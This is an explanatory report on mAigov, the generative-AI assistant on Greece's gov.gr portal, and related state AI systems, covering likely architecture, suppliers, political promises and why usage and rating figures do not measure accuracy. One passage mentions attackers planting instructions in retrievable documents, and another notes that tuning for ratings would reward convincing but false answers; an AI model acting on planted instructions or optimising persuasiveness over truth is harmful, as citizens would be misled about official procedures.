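# Dimitris Papastergiou and generative AI in Greek public administration: the mAigov assistant and related systems

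## Papastergiou, gov.gr and how mAigov answers a question

mAigov is a generative-AI assistant on gov.gr, the Greek state's single online portal for public services. Someone who wants a certificate, a permit or a benefit asks about it in ordinary words, and mAigov replies with a short written explanation and a pointer to the right service. Greece's Ministry of Digital Governance, which also calls it the "Digital Assistant", opened it to the public on 12 December 2023.

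Dimitris Papastergiou comes from Trikala, a town in central Greece. He studied at the National Technical University of Athens and was mayor of Trikala from 2014 to 2023. He became Minister of Digital Governance on 27 June 2023, less than six months before mAigov appeared. By 27 February 2026, when the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance issued the press release *Νέα μεγάλη αύξηση των ψηφιακών συναλλαγών με το Δημόσιο* (2026), his title had expanded to Minister of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence. He still held the post in November 2026, when iefimerida.gr's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026) reported on the projects the government hoped to advance or finish before the next elections.

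### The portal and the register

gov.gr dates from March 2020, according to EKT, Greece's National Documentation Centre. People use it to issue official documents to themselves and to submit declarations. By the end of December 2023 some 8.36 million of them had done so at least once, by the count in gov.gr's *New services* (2024), in a country of a little over ten million. The portal gained 38 services in that month alone. A catalogue that grows at this rate becomes hard to search, and until mAigov arrived visitors searched it by predefined keywords, as Athens24's *First impressions of newly operating "Digital Assistant" of gov.gr* explains. That works well for someone who already knows what the state calls the thing they need.

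The second catalogue is MITOS, the national register of administrative procedures. For each procedure it records the steps, the cost, the number of supporting documents and the time the state needs. A gov.gr service can be used online, whereas a MITOS entry describes a procedure that may still have to be completed in person. In March 2024 the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance listed MITOS among the state's open data in *Απάντηση επί της υπ’ αρ. 1357 Ερώτησης του βουλευτή κ. Γεωργίου Καραμέρου*, a reply to a member of parliament. Anyone can therefore compare what mAigov writes about a procedure with its MITOS entry.

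In October 2023 Papastergiou told a conference in Athens that the new gov.gr with its chatbot would go live in about 20 days, as pagenews.gr's *ECONOMIST* (2023) reported. It took about four weeks longer. He showed mAigov to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis first and then to journalists. Athens24 misprints the date as "December 124th", and the date is also easy to confuse with the launch of a separate Cypriot assistant that has the same generic name. Fast Forward's *Cyprus Launches First AI-Powered "Digital Assistant" on gov.cy* covers the Cypriot system, which opened a year later, in December 2024, and started with questions on social insurance.

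### One question, from the box to the answer

Athens24's list of launch questions includes whether a son born in 2010 qualifies for the Youth Pass, a state allowance for people aged 18 and 19. A boy born in 2010 turned 13 in 2023, so the right answer was almost certainly no. Athens24 does not give mAigov's reply, but the route such a question has to take can be traced.

The parent opens a small window on the gov.gr home page, on a phone, tablet or computer, and types or speaks the question. Software turns speech into text, but the ministry has not said which product does this. The parent does not log in. mAigov has no details of the person asking, and its makers set it up not to request or accept data such as passwords or payment details, according to the launch report in Parianos Typos. It therefore cannot look the boy up in any state file and has only the birth year given in the question.

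mAigov also takes the first question of a conversation into account and keeps the exchange in memory until it ends, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The “mAigov” now supports 25 Languages* (2024), a joint press release with Papastergiou's ministry. If the parent then asks "and his older sister?", those words alone give the software nothing to search for, so it has to carry the Youth Pass over from the previous turn. Systems of this sort usually do this by resending the earlier turns with each new question.

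mAigov then searches the two catalogues and composes its answer from the results. At launch, the catalogues held between 1,607 and 1,610 gov.gr services, depending on the report, and 3,270 MITOS procedures.

The component that writes is a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer by predicting likely words. It takes the text so far, gives every possible next fragment a probability, adds one of the likely ones and repeats the calculation. For an answer made of fragments w1 to wn, the model's probability for the whole is a product:

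P(w1, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

Every factor depends on the text before it, including the question and any instructions. The formula has no step for looking up the age rule of a Greek allowance. If the training text contained little about the Youth Pass, or described last year's version, the model can still produce a fluent sentence with the wrong age.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. The British government's outline of its own assistant follows this pattern. A diagram in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) runs from the user's question to information retrieval, then to generation by a large language model, then to the response.

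The finding step often works by arithmetic on meaning. A separate model turns each document, or each passage of it, into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. The software then scores each passage d against the question q by the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A score near 1 means that the vectors point almost the same way. The software gives the few highest-scoring passages to the language model with an instruction to answer from them. Keyword matching can also find passages, and many systems combine the two methods.

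For the Youth Pass, the search should find the entry for the allowance, with its age rule. The model still has to work out the boy's age from his birth year and today's date, then compare it with the rule. Retrieval helps only by supplying the rule, provided the entry contains it and is up to date.

Athens24 includes mAigov's replies in two other exchanges. In one, a user asked it to issue a marital status certificate. mAigov answered that it could not issue certificates. It explained that the user could get one online with their Taxisnet passwords (the tax administration's login, which gov.gr also uses), or through a citizens' service centre or the municipality, and gave the link. mAigov therefore acts as a guide and does not carry out the procedure itself.

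The other question was how to establish a dance school. The reply explained how a legal entity under private law sets up an amateur dance school, although the person had specified neither the amateur status nor the legal entity. It also covered the director of studies, the articles of association, the building permit and the founder's military obligations. Most likely, the search ranked one MITOS procedure first and the model based its answer closely on it, including its narrow scope. A private individual who wanted to open a professional school would have received a well-sourced answer that did not apply to them.

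At the end the user can rate the conversation.

### What the ministry has described and what has to be inferred

The ministry does not appear to have published an architecture document for mAigov. Its March 2024 reply to parliament on openness in AI covers European language-model projects, supercomputing and open data, but does not describe how mAigov works.

Official statements and launch reports establish that mAigov takes typed or spoken input, remembers earlier parts of the conversation, searches gov.gr and MITOS, replies in writing and collects a rating, and that its language technology is Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. It is a fairly safe inference that these parts work together as retrieval-augmented generation. According to the joint press release, mAigov searches named catalogues, which a language model cannot do on its own. The release also gives the catalogues' size as 1,670 services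 and 3,296 procedures, up from the December figures after only six weeks. Adding entries to a searchable index is routine, while retraining a model for each batch of new services would be slow and expensive. This second point carries less weight because the release may simply be quoting the portal's latest totals. It remains unknown how the software splits and ranks the entries, how many it passes to the model, what instructions the model receives and what happens when the search finds nothing useful.

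Statements that mAigov learns from its users are harder to interpret. At the launch, Papastergiou told users that the more they used the service, the more it was "getting 'trained'", according to RE+D magazine's *New AI widget mAigov was launched to assist online public services* (2023), which took its account from the state news agency. To Vima explained that mAigov was released as a beta, or trial version, because such systems need time to learn from what users enter. The internal settings of a language model in a commercial cloud service normally stay fixed while people use it. Improvement more plausibly came from staff who reviewed questions and ratings and then corrected catalogue entries, the search or the instructions. They may also have trained a model further on collected conversations. The Greek Ministry of Digital Governance's *Terms of Use* for mAiGreece, a sister assistant for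 tourists, list training among the purposes for keeping chats but do not specify what the training consists of.

### Suppliers, money and limits

The contractor is OTE, Greece's former state telephone company. OTE looks after the infrastructure and the technical help desk, Parianos Typos reported. Two subcontractors, the consultancy Accenture and the Greek software firm UBITECH, implemented the system. Microsoft provides Azure OpenAI, a cloud service through which customers send text to OpenAI's models and receive the output. Greece contributed the two catalogues and the software around the model, but did not build or train the model itself.

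The EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility funded mAigov through the ministry's contract for cloud services, according to RE+D magazine. Information Society, the state body that runs public IT projects, monitors that contract. RE+D magazine gives no price for mAigov itself, which may never have had a separate one because it was bought as part of a wider cloud contract. In slides from February 2024, OTE (2024) listed a dedicated two-gigabit connection from the data centre of the state's General Secretariat for Information Systems to Microsoft's Azure region in Amsterdam. The slides cover the state's cloud services in general, so they show that the connection existed but not whether mAigov's questions travel along it.

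Microsoft (2024) describes mAigov as a chatbot for more than 5,000 government processes. The figure looks like the sum of the gov.gr and MITOS catalogues, which was 4,877 at launch and 4,966 in late January. It probably overstates the number of different things a person can ask about, since a procedure may well appear in both.

At launch mAigov could handle 240 conversations a minute, in Greek only, and Athens24 adds that no session could last longer than five minutes. It is unclear whether the limit applied to conversations, because Parianos Typos reports about 240 questions a minute in one paragraph and 250 simultaneous users in another. If 240 new conversations could start each minute and each ran the full five minutes, up to 1,200 would be open at once. If the limit applied to questions, a few hundred active users could reach it. Early traffic was well below 240 a minute in either case,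 with 4,500 queries in the first two and a half hours, an average of 30 a minute. The ministry gave no reason for the limits. Azure OpenAI restricts how much text a customer can send per minute, and every exchange costs money, so both may have been factors.

Dimosthenis Anagnostopoulos, the ministry's secretary general for information systems, made the doubtful claim at the launch that there was "nothing like it" on the European continent. The OECD's *Virtual Assistant for Public Services* describes a Portuguese chatbot that does much the same job. It runs on the same Microsoft cloud and uses ChatGPT 3.5, a model that was already available a year before mAigov opened. The two projects were at least close contemporaries.

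### Twenty-five languages, and changes since

On 25 January 2024 Papastergiou and the foreign minister, George Gerapetritis, presented a version that works in 25 languages: Albanian and the 24 official languages of the EU. They intended it for Greeks living abroad and for foreigners who live in Greece or want to visit or invest there. Pontos News gave sample questions about residence permit requirements, travelling with a pet and opening a business. The state news agency, AMNA, reported in *Digital assistant mAigov for civil services information now available in 25 languages* that mAigov could also handle Chinese or Arabic and that spoken replies were planned.

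mAigov could add 24 languages in only six weeks largely because large language models learn from text in many languages and can read a Greek passage and answer in Polish. Search is trickier, because the software has to match a question in Polish to an entry that officials wrote in Greek. It can either translate the question first or use vectors that place both languages in the same space. The ministry has not said which method mAigov uses. Quality may also vary across the 25 languages, as models generally have far less Maltese or Irish text to learn from than English.

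No later change of supplier is known. A later Proto Thema report on mAigov and mAiGreece named the same contractor, two subcontractors and Microsoft technology. In 2026 Papastergiou announced agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Carassava reports in *Greece Secures AI Pledges from Tech Giants to Revamp Digital State Services* that the agreements are meant to make gov.gr easier to use for elderly people and people with disabilities. This could eventually affect mAigov too. The banner on gov.gr was still labelled BETA in July 2026, two and a half years after the launch.

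Neither the ministry nor Microsoft appears to have said publicly which OpenAI model mAigov started with or which one it uses today. Microsoft withdraws old models from its cloud service after a time, so the one that answered the first questions in December 2023 has very probably been replaced. If so, answers from the first weeks are weak evidence of how mAigov would answer the same questions now.

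## What Papastergiou said AI would do for the state, and what was delivered

When Papastergiou presented mAigov in December 2023, he expected a "multiplier effect" for both citizens and the administration. He said the assistant "will, eventually, replace some of the ways that the state interacts with citizens" and that more AI applications would follow. He also called AI a great challenge for humanity, which RE+D magazine attributed to "sheer enthusiasm" rather than worry. He said little about mistakes, except that people should use the assistant and "judge for themselves if the answers it provides are correct", which is hard to do for someone who is asking because they do not know the rule.

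Neither aim came with a number. The closest thing to a measurement came on 9 June 2026, at a ministry event for the sixth anniversary of gov.gr. Papastergiou said there that simpler, digital services had saved €312 million, as NewsIT (2026) reported. He added that they had cut the time procedures take by 88% for citizens and businesses and by nearly 98% for the administration. These figures cover six years of digitisation as a whole, so AI's contribution is unknown. gov.gr was more than three years old when mAigov arrived, and submitting a form from home saves time whether or not a chatbot pointed the person to it.

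At the same event, the government described one integrated service that people can reach through a citizens' service centre, the portal, the telephone or a chatbot. Two and a half years on, the chatbot had supplemented the older channels rather than replaced them. It may well have spared people some visits and calls, but the ministry does not seem to have published a count.

### The promise at Delphi

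In April 2024, at the Delphi Economic Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business people, Papastergiou said that within a week the assistant would "begin to interact and do things". According to Proto Thema's *Delphi Economic Forum*, he gave the example of a marriage certificate. The chatbot would ask for the user's consent, generate the certificate and send it to the user's gov.gr mailbox within seconds.

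mAigov answers people who have not logged in, and in its early days it told a user that it could not issue certificates. To issue one, it would have to identify the user, presumably through a Taxisnet login inside the chat, record their consent, request the entry from the civil registry and file the result in the right mailbox. A language model is useful mainly at the start, to recognise that "I need proof that I'm married" is a request for this certificate. Ordinary software does the rest, and gov.gr already had much of it because people could order certificates there. The promise was technically plausible, but a week was very little time unless the work was almost done.

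Papastergiou probably did not keep the promise that mAigov would issue documents. The best evidence is the Ministry of Digital Governance's reply of 5 June 2026 to a parliamentary question from Frangiskos Parasyris MP. Parasyris had asked about surveys that put Greece near the bottom on AI and productivity, so the ministry had good reason to list what its systems could do. It wrote that mAigov helps people search for services and procedures in natural language, and it did not mention issuing documents. Digital Watch's *Greece advances digital transformation with AI, interoperability and cybersecurity measures* summarises Papastergiou's own case for mAigov in 2026, which rested on the number of queries. If mAigov had been issuing certificates for two years, he would surely have cited their number too.

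This is an argument from silence, and a short trial in 2024 could have escaped notice. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *mAigov* page also describes the assistant only as a source of information, but it may predate the promise, so it is weak evidence.

There may be an innocent explanation, which is that new connections between government systems could have made the certificate feature pointless. At Delphi, Papastergiou said the chatbot would send certificates "at least for the time being", because the government meant to abolish many of them. If one authority can fetch a marriage record directly from another, the citizen doesn't need to order a certificate. By 2026 he was promoting legislation with more than 800 new connections, according to Digital Watch, and in November Athens Voice (2026) reported the connections and his announcement that a "gov.gr 2.0" was coming. He does not appear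 to have given this explanation himself.

### An assistant for visitors

The Ministry of Tourism and Papastergiou's ministry created the mAiGreece assistant for visitors to Greece. The gov.gr page *mAiGreece* lists the assistant's topics: hospitals, health centres, police stations, embassies and consulates, museums, and beaches with a Blue Flag, an international award for clean and well-run beaches. The assistant also draws on the official tourism site and a set of frequent questions. Most of this is information about places, which changes slowly. The right answer rarely depends on the age, income or family status of the person asking, whereas questions about benefits are difficult because their answers do. mAiGreece works in 31 languages, the same 25 as mAigov plus Chinese, Japanese, Turkish, Hebrew, Arabic and Korean.

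Unlike mAigov, it can also trigger an action. A button marked 112, the European emergency number, texts the user's location to the operations centre of the Ministry of Civil Protection. The user presses the button, so the language model apparently plays no part in deciding whether to call for help. That seems sensible, because a model that misread a message could raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency.

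### How the Cadastre tool reads a contract

The Hellenic Cadastre keeps the country's property records. Its AI tool comes much closer to an official decision than either chatbot does, but it is decision support, meaning that software prepares the decision and a person takes it. The fullest account is *From months to days* (2024), a customer story from Microsoft, which sells the underlying Azure OpenAI service and was due to host the Cadastre's digitised archive of a billion pages. The story's figures come from Konstantinos Kyranakis, then Papastergiou's deputy. Microsoft has a commercial interest in a good result, while the two men had an interest only because Kyranakis ran the programme and Papastergiou headed the ministry.

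Before the change, a buyer took a stack of documents to the local registry. One employee read some 300 pages, made notes and wrote an assessment. Another later read everything again and typed it into an old computer system. The process now runs like this:

1. A lawyer, notary or other professional files the transaction online for the citizen.
2. The software reads the contract and sorts it into a category, such as a purchase or an inheritance.
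3. It applies the legal rules for that category.
4. It drafts an assessment of the document.
5. The director of the registry approves or rejects the application.

Microsoft does not explain how the third step works. If programmers have written the rules as ordinary code, the same facts always produce the same result, and mistakes come mainly from misreading the contract. If the language model applies the rules from written instructions, it can misapply the law as well as misread the contract.

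Kyranakis said that an assessment used to take up to three hours and now takes less than ten minutes, and that its cost had fallen from €15 to €0.11. Fifteen euros for three hours is €5 an hour, which is very little for someone qualified to review contracts, so the typical assessment probably took much less than three hours. Even at €5 an hour, two minutes of an official's time would cost about €0.17, more than the new total. The €0.11 almost certainly covers the computing charge but not the person who approves the result, so it can hardly be compared with the €15. The saving is probably real, but far smaller than the factor of 136 the figures suggest.

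He also said that the Cadastre could validate a whole transaction in days instead of months. Since the reading took three hours at most, nearly all of those months must have been waiting time. Faster assessment and online filing both help clear the queue, and by then 90% of transactions at the local offices were done online. The tool accounts for some of the improvement, but it is impossible to tell how much.

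Microsoft gives no error rate. The OECD's *Ψηφιακός βοηθός του gov.gr*, a page from its collection of national AI policies, contains only a forecast, in its entry on the Cadastre, that the tool will reduce errors. The safety of the arrangement depends on how often the draft is wrong and how often the director notices. The second figure matters more as people come to rely on the drafts. About 150 people have approving authority, and Kyranakis says most of them are not very comfortable with technology. The ministry also ranks the local offices on leaderboards with real-time performance data. If speed counts towards the ranking, a director has a reason to accept a plausible draft without reading the contract.

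The Cadastre also has a chatbot for citizens' questions. Staff collect the harder questions every week and update the chatbot's knowledge base, so this chatbot, at least, improves with use because people edit the material it searches.

According to a Microsoft report cited in a To Vima article on AI in the Greek state, public servants could save up to 23 million working hours a week. Greece has fewer than a million public employees, so each would have to save more than 23 hours, over half a normal working week. The report's estimates of possible savings per person are much lower, at two hours a week in education and 6.5 in public safety. The total must therefore refer to a much larger workforce, and it does not show how much time Greece has saved.

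### What was running in 2026, and what was still a plan

mAigov, mAiGreece and the Cadastre tool were the only AI services for citizens that the ministry presented as working in its June 2026 answer. None of its newer projects seems to have had a pilot of the usual kind, in which a few offices try a system and someone publishes the results. The closest thing to one is mAigov itself, which carried its beta label in front of the whole country.

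The ministry wrote that it was putting an international framework agreement for public-sector AI out to tender. Under such an agreement, suppliers compete once for a place, and public bodies can then order work from them on terms already set. This one would cover analysis, design and development for ministries and other bodies. It could matter more than any single chatbot, because it would make AI much easier for the rest of the state to buy. In June 2026, however, it was still only a way to order systems.

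A separate project to bring AI into the administration had already started. The ministry said its goals were a national model for governing AI and better skills among officials. The OECD's more specific entry says the project focuses on managing staff and simplifying procedures, with AI tools to support staff management and decision-making, so it would affect civil servants too. No results have appeared.

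Training is the most practical obstacle to the ministry's plans. Stavros Asthenidis, chief executive of Information Society, said at Delphi in 2024 that most public employees were middle-aged and hard to train in new technologies. Kyranakis called skills the biggest challenge for the public sector. In its answer, the ministry mentions courses and guidelines for officials, a community of experts and a free guide to AI for the public, but does not say how many officials have completed any training.

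Two further items are agreements to cooperate rather than services that anyone can use. On 18 May 2026 the ministry's AI secretariat, which has answered directly to Papastergiou since its creation in July 2025, signed a memorandum with a Greek research institute. The Athena Research Center's *Signing of a Memorandum of Understanding between the Special Secretariat* (2026) gives its purpose as joint work on AI and data science for the administration. A month later Reporter.gr (2026) reported that Greece and the European Commission were working together on AI in public administration.

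The best-known plan of the year concerns voice. On 28 May 2026 Papastergiou signed a memorandum with ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company, with Prime Minister Mitsotakis in attendance. It covers public services, tourism and the preservation of Greek dialects, according to the Athena Research Center (2026), a partner. Carassava, in *Greece Signs AI Voice Deal With ElevenLabs to Add Conversational Interfaces*, made the public services work sound close to settled, describing a plan to add spoken conversation across more than 2,200 services, first for older people, people with impaired sight and Greeks abroad. ElevenLabs' *Voice AI for Greece* is more cautious, saying that the partners are "exploring" voice AI for government call centres and gov.gr.

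The cautious version fits what followed. At the anniversary event twelve days later, service by voice recognition was still a future plan. mAigov has accepted spoken questions since its launch, so the new feature would presumably be a conversation in which the system also speaks. By December 2026, the part of the partnership that had visibly begun was the one furthest from public administration. Researchers from ElevenLabs and Athena had recorded people in Crete to preserve the local dialect, NewsIT reported on 2 December.

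Commentators sometimes claimed more than this. In *Η Επίσημη Είσοδος της AI στο Δημόσιο* (2026), Hara Mitsogianni treated the memorandum as the first tangible proof that generative AI had entered the core of the Greek state. The Cadastre's use of it to draft legal assessments, since 2024 at the latest, is much stronger evidence. Her larger point, that the state now has to guard against algorithmic error, already applies to the Cadastre.

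Papastergiou had also said at Delphi that Greece needed "not just to consume artificial intelligence, but to also produce". The main step towards this is Daedalus, a national supercomputer with a budget of €58.9 million and a planned speed of 89 petaflops, or 89 million billion calculations a second. It will serve Pharos, the Greek member of a network of EU-backed computing centres called AI Factories. The OECD's entry gives early 2026 as the expected start, but in June the ministry still expected it to start within the year. The three services citizens already encounter all use Microsoft's technology.

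### From enthusiasm to outside checks

At Delphi in 2024 Papastergiou dismissed the gravest worries about AI, saying Greece would find solutions "without fears that the universe and human species will disappear". Two years later he spoke about risk differently. He told a conference in Greece on 4 June 2026 that AI was already changing the economy and the administration, and that society was keen to use it but also wanted clear rules and protection (Capital.gr, 2026).

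He was then preparing the Greek law that applies the EU's AI Act. In July, with the bill before parliament, he called it "extremely necessary and useful", according to Sofokleousin.gr (2026). Around the same time, he said the debate about AI was first of all about trust. According to Enikos' *AI Act στην Ελλάδα* (2026), the reasoning behind the rules is that a chatbot that answers citizens' questions does not need the same safeguards as a system that can affect someone's job or access to an essential public service. By that reasoning, the Cadastre tool needs more care than mAigov, whatever its exact legal category.

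On 1 December 2026, at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels, Papastergiou said that governments cannot leave it to technology companies to decide how much risk societies can bear (Ta Nea, 2026). Sofokleousin.gr reported that he also proposed that the AI Factories lend computing power to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, so that Europe could independently test the safeguards of AI systems and verify companies' assurances. Besides computing power, this would require people who know how to probe the models and access to the models themselves.

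Much of his speech was about children. He warned that chatbots and AI companions could make them emotionally dependent and harm their mental health and friendships. He wanted providers to build in protection from the design stage. He also asked for rules that would not burden only European innovation.

Papastergiou's emphasis changed, though he may not have changed his mind. In July and December he treated public trust as the condition for using AI more widely, and he kept signing agreements with AI companies throughout the year. In 2023 he left checking to individual users of mAigov, but by the end of 2026 he wanted a public authority with its own computers to do it, at least for the companies' models. The same principle would suit the Cadastre, where the only public evidence of the tool's performance is still a supplier's customer story.

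## What the usage figures say about mAigov's accuracy

Within days of mAigov's launch, counts of questions, follow-up questions and users' ratings began to appear. None of these figures comes from checking whether the answers were correct, although newspapers soon treated them as if they did.

### The first six days

mAigov received 63,000 questions in its first three days, 56,900 of them counted as legitimate. The Greek Herald's *mAigov digital assistant now available for Greeks abroad* gives a "dialogue rate" of 30%, meaning that people asked for clarification of the first reply about 17,000 times. After six days the total was 110,000, about 97,000 of them on public services, according to ministry figures in To Vima. That implies roughly 47,000 questions in the second three days.

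| | First three days | First six days | Days four to six (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63,000 | 110,000 | 47,000 |
| On public services | 56,900 | 97,000 | 40,100 |
| Needed a follow-up | about 17,000 | about 25,000 | about 8,000 |
| First-answer rate | 70% | 74% | about 80% |

Most of the remaining questions came from people testing the assistant, such as whether the earth is flat and how to find a spouse. To Vima's *Greek State’s New Digital Assistant Fields some 63K questions* reports that when someone asked where to find a girlfriend, mAigov apologised and said it was there to give information about the Greek government. This was a sensible response to a question that was easy to refuse.

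Identity cards were the most common subject, with 15.17% of questions after three days and 29.61% after six. Demand probably did not double, because the eight topics in the six-day list add up to exactly 100%, which almost certainly means that the later percentages exclude questions on all other subjects. Even the lower share is roughly 9,000 questions in three days. A mistake in that one catalogue entry could therefore have reached thousands of people, while a mistake about a rare permit would barely have affected any total.

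### How a wrong answer counts as a success

The 70% is simply what remains after subtracting the 30% dialogue rate from 100. The Greek Herald nevertheless wrote that 70% of users "found satisfactory answers with the first response", and To Vima's subheading said that the app "managed to answer 70% of legitimate questions". Both go further than the number does. It records that nobody asked again, and people stop asking for different reasons:

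first-answer rate = right and accepted + wrong and believed + given up

Only the total is public. If mAigov had wrongly told the parent in the Youth Pass example that a boy born in 2010 qualified, and the parent had believed it and closed the window, the exchange would have counted as a success. An exchange would also have counted as a success if the user had found the reply useless and phoned the municipality instead. If a parent had correctly been told that the boy didn't qualify and had then asked about an older sister, the exchange might have counted as a failure.

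The measure also penalises useful clarifying questions. mAigov would have served the person who wanted to open a dance school better by asking whether the school was amateur or professional, but that would have required a second turn and so lowered the rate.

The base of the percentage is also unclear. If the 56,900 questions include the 17,000 clarifications, there were about 39,900 opening questions. If each clarification followed a different opening question, about 22,900 opening questions, or 57%, ended at the first answer. The ministry does not seem to have published its calculation.

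### The 2,417 ratings

Users left 2,417 ratings in the first six days, 1,876 of them positive and 541 negative. That is 78% positive, but only one rating for every 45 questions or so. If the people who rated had been a random sample, this would have been plenty. The usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.776 × 0.224 / 2,417) ≈ 0.017,

or less than two percentage points either way. They were not a random sample, because they chose to rate, and the formula takes no account of that.

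mAigov received about 3.5 positive ratings for each negative one, but satisfied and dissatisfied users may not have been equally likely to leave a rating. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to leave one, the true ratio would be about 7 to 1, and 87% of all users would have been satisfied. If satisfied users were twice as likely, it would be about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Nothing published shows which estimate is closer.

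Even if every user rated mAigov, the ratings would measure satisfaction at the end of the chat, before someone who was told to bring the wrong document finds out at the counter.

### From 300,000 dialogues to 3.9 million chats

According to a joint release from the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mAigov had held more than 300,000 dialogues by 25 January 2024, 44 days after its launch. That is about 6,800 a day. A counter on gov.gr showed more than 1.6 million conversations in a copy of the site from about May 2025, and more than 2.3 million in one from about August. In 2026 it showed more than 3.9 million, on pages including the one for the *Hellenic Data Protection Authority*.

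These dates are approximate because they show when someone saved a copy of a page, not when the ministry updated the counter. A copy of gov.gr's *Statistics* page from April 2026 still showed 2.3 million, when other gov.gr pages already showed 3.9 million. The higher figure was unchanged in July. The counts are therefore a poor guide to rises or falls over a few months. From January 2024 to April 2026, the assistant averaged roughly 4,400 chats a day, fewer than in the first six weeks but still a lot for a tool that many people presumably tried once out of curiosity.

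Steady use is weak evidence that people find mAigov helpful. It is even weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the assistant sits on the state's main portal and its users often have no quick way to check them. Accuracy also matters more at high volume. If one chat in twenty contained a serious mistake, 195,000 of 3.9 million chats would contain one.

### Where errors enter, and which ones go unnoticed

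mAigov can give a wrong answer because it misunderstood the question. Speech software may mishear a word, or the model may take a question about renewing a passport as one about getting a first passport. When the reply is plainly about something else, the mistake is fairly harmless because the user tries again, which raises the dialogue rate.

The search can also return the wrong procedure. Many Greek administrative procedures have similar names but different conditions. A reply based on the wrong one will look official and complete, so a user must already know the difference to object.

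An outdated register entry is even harder to notice. If a fee changes and officials have not yet updated MITOS, mAigov can find the right entry, copy it accurately and still give the wrong fee. Comparing the answer with MITOS would not reveal the error, because the two would match.

Finally, the model may add something that no catalogue entry contains. In *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery*, Papadopoulos, Alexopoulos and Charalabidis (2025) attribute such inventions to the fact that language models generate text by likelihood. They cite research in which models invented material at least 58% of the time on legal tasks. That figure should not be applied to mAigov, which answers simpler questions and has a catalogue to draw on. They also compared four chatbot designs on fifteen criteria and judged retrieval-augmented generation the most balanced, but warn that an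 attacker can plant instructions in documents that the software is likely to retrieve. To do this with mAigov, an attacker would presumably first need to gain access to an official catalogue.

The errors build on each other. For an answer to be right, roughly speaking, every stage has to go well:

P(right) = P(question understood) × P(right entry found) × P(entry up to date) × P(nothing invented)

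where each factor assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. With 95% at each stage, an invented figure for illustration, the product is only 81%. Users would notice mainly the failures at the first stage, so the first-answer rate is least sensitive to the mistakes that do most damage.

A chatbot that draws on official sources can still give wrong answers. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, two months before mAigov, and promised business owners reliable information drawn from more than 2,000 official pages and articles. The chatbot gave dangerously incorrect answers about some of the city's most basic rules, according to ITC.ua's *New York City's AI chatbot gives false answers about city rules*. These failures are a good reason to check mAigov's answers, though they are not evidence that it fails in the same way.

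### "Not entirely correct": the claim that mAigov learns

At the launch, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis asked people to be understanding if the first replies were "not entirely correct" and said the assistant could learn as it handled more interactions (Greek City Times, 2023). He expected the beta label to come off very soon, but it was still there in July 2026.

The warning was fair, but the explanation implied that errors were an early problem that more use would fix. More use probably helps only if staff act on what people write.

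Staff could draw on mAigov's anonymised queries, which were kept for 20 days according to RE+D magazine, and on its negative ratings. There were 541 of these ratings in the first six days, or about 90 a day, few enough for a small team to read. But users who believe a wrong answer don't complain or ask a follow-up question about it, so staff who looked only at complaints would miss the error. Adjusting the system to raise the first-answer rate or the ratings would reward convincing answers, whether or not they were true.

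The best numerical support for the learning claim is the large rise in the first-answer rate, from 70% in the first three days to about 80% in the next three. Staff may have fixed the answers to a few very common questions, which would have been enough to raise the average. But daily questions also fell from 21,000 to fewer than 16,000, so some people who were only curious had probably stopped using mAigov, and those who stayed may have learned to write fuller questions. Putting the same questions to mAigov at intervals and marking the answers against the same key would help separate these explanations, but the ministry has published no such test.

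### What a published test looks like

There appears to be no public audit, academic evaluation or press test that systematically checks mAigov's answers, so the apparent lack of well-documented, plainly false answers is only weak evidence that it is accurate. The closest case is the dance-school reply in Athens24, which answered too narrow a question. In its June 2026 answer to parliament, the Ministry of Digital Governance called mAigov the Greek state's first large-scale AI assistant but gave no accuracy figure.

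The nearest Greek work is *Chatbot Technology Assessment*, which had people rate 40 chatbots used by companies and organisations in Greece on qualities including accuracy. Those ratings rest on personal impressions, so they have the same weakness as the ones on gov.gr. Elsewhere, testers have checked chatbots' replies against known correct answers. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 computer-generated citizens' questions to general-purpose AI models and compared the replies with official guidance on gov.uk. The consumer organisation Which? tested the British government's own chatbot on common tax questions from its readers. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) evaluates an assistant for a state catalogue of procedures in Tlaxcala, Mexico, and compares it with reported systems in Portugal, Italy, Argentina and Ecuador, but none in Greece.

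The most useful comparison is with Portugal's gov.pt assistant, because it does almost the same job as mAigov. It opened in January 2025, requires no login and uses retrieval-augmented generation over pages on more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues tested it in partnership with the agency that runs the portal (*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, 2026).

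The researchers went through the site theme by theme, picked out 125 passages, and wrote a question that each passage answered. They added 12 questions on unrelated matters, such as a recipe for cod, and nine that sounded plausible but had no answer on the site, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot reading. An AI model then rewrote all 146 in a chattier form. For example, a question about how to report an archaeological find became a story about someone who came across old-looking objects on a walk. The researchers chose and corrected the rewritten versions they used, which brought the total to 292 questions.

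On 2 October 2025 they entered the questions into gov.pt by hand and collected the replies. A separate language model compared each reply with the reference answer and scored the similarity from 0 to 5. gov.pt averaged 4.02 on the direct questions and 4.01 on the chatty ones. It also declined all 61 further questions that a public body's chatbot should not answer, including a request for a diagnosis of depression.

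The researchers' own system, built on a Portuguese model that runs on local computers, scored 4.14 and 3.97. The same model scored 3.53 and 3.55 without retrieval, which supports the general case for the retrieval design that mAigov probably uses. The system still scored zero on 6% of the questions it should have answered because it wrongly classified them as outside its subject, a failure that a user would at least notice.

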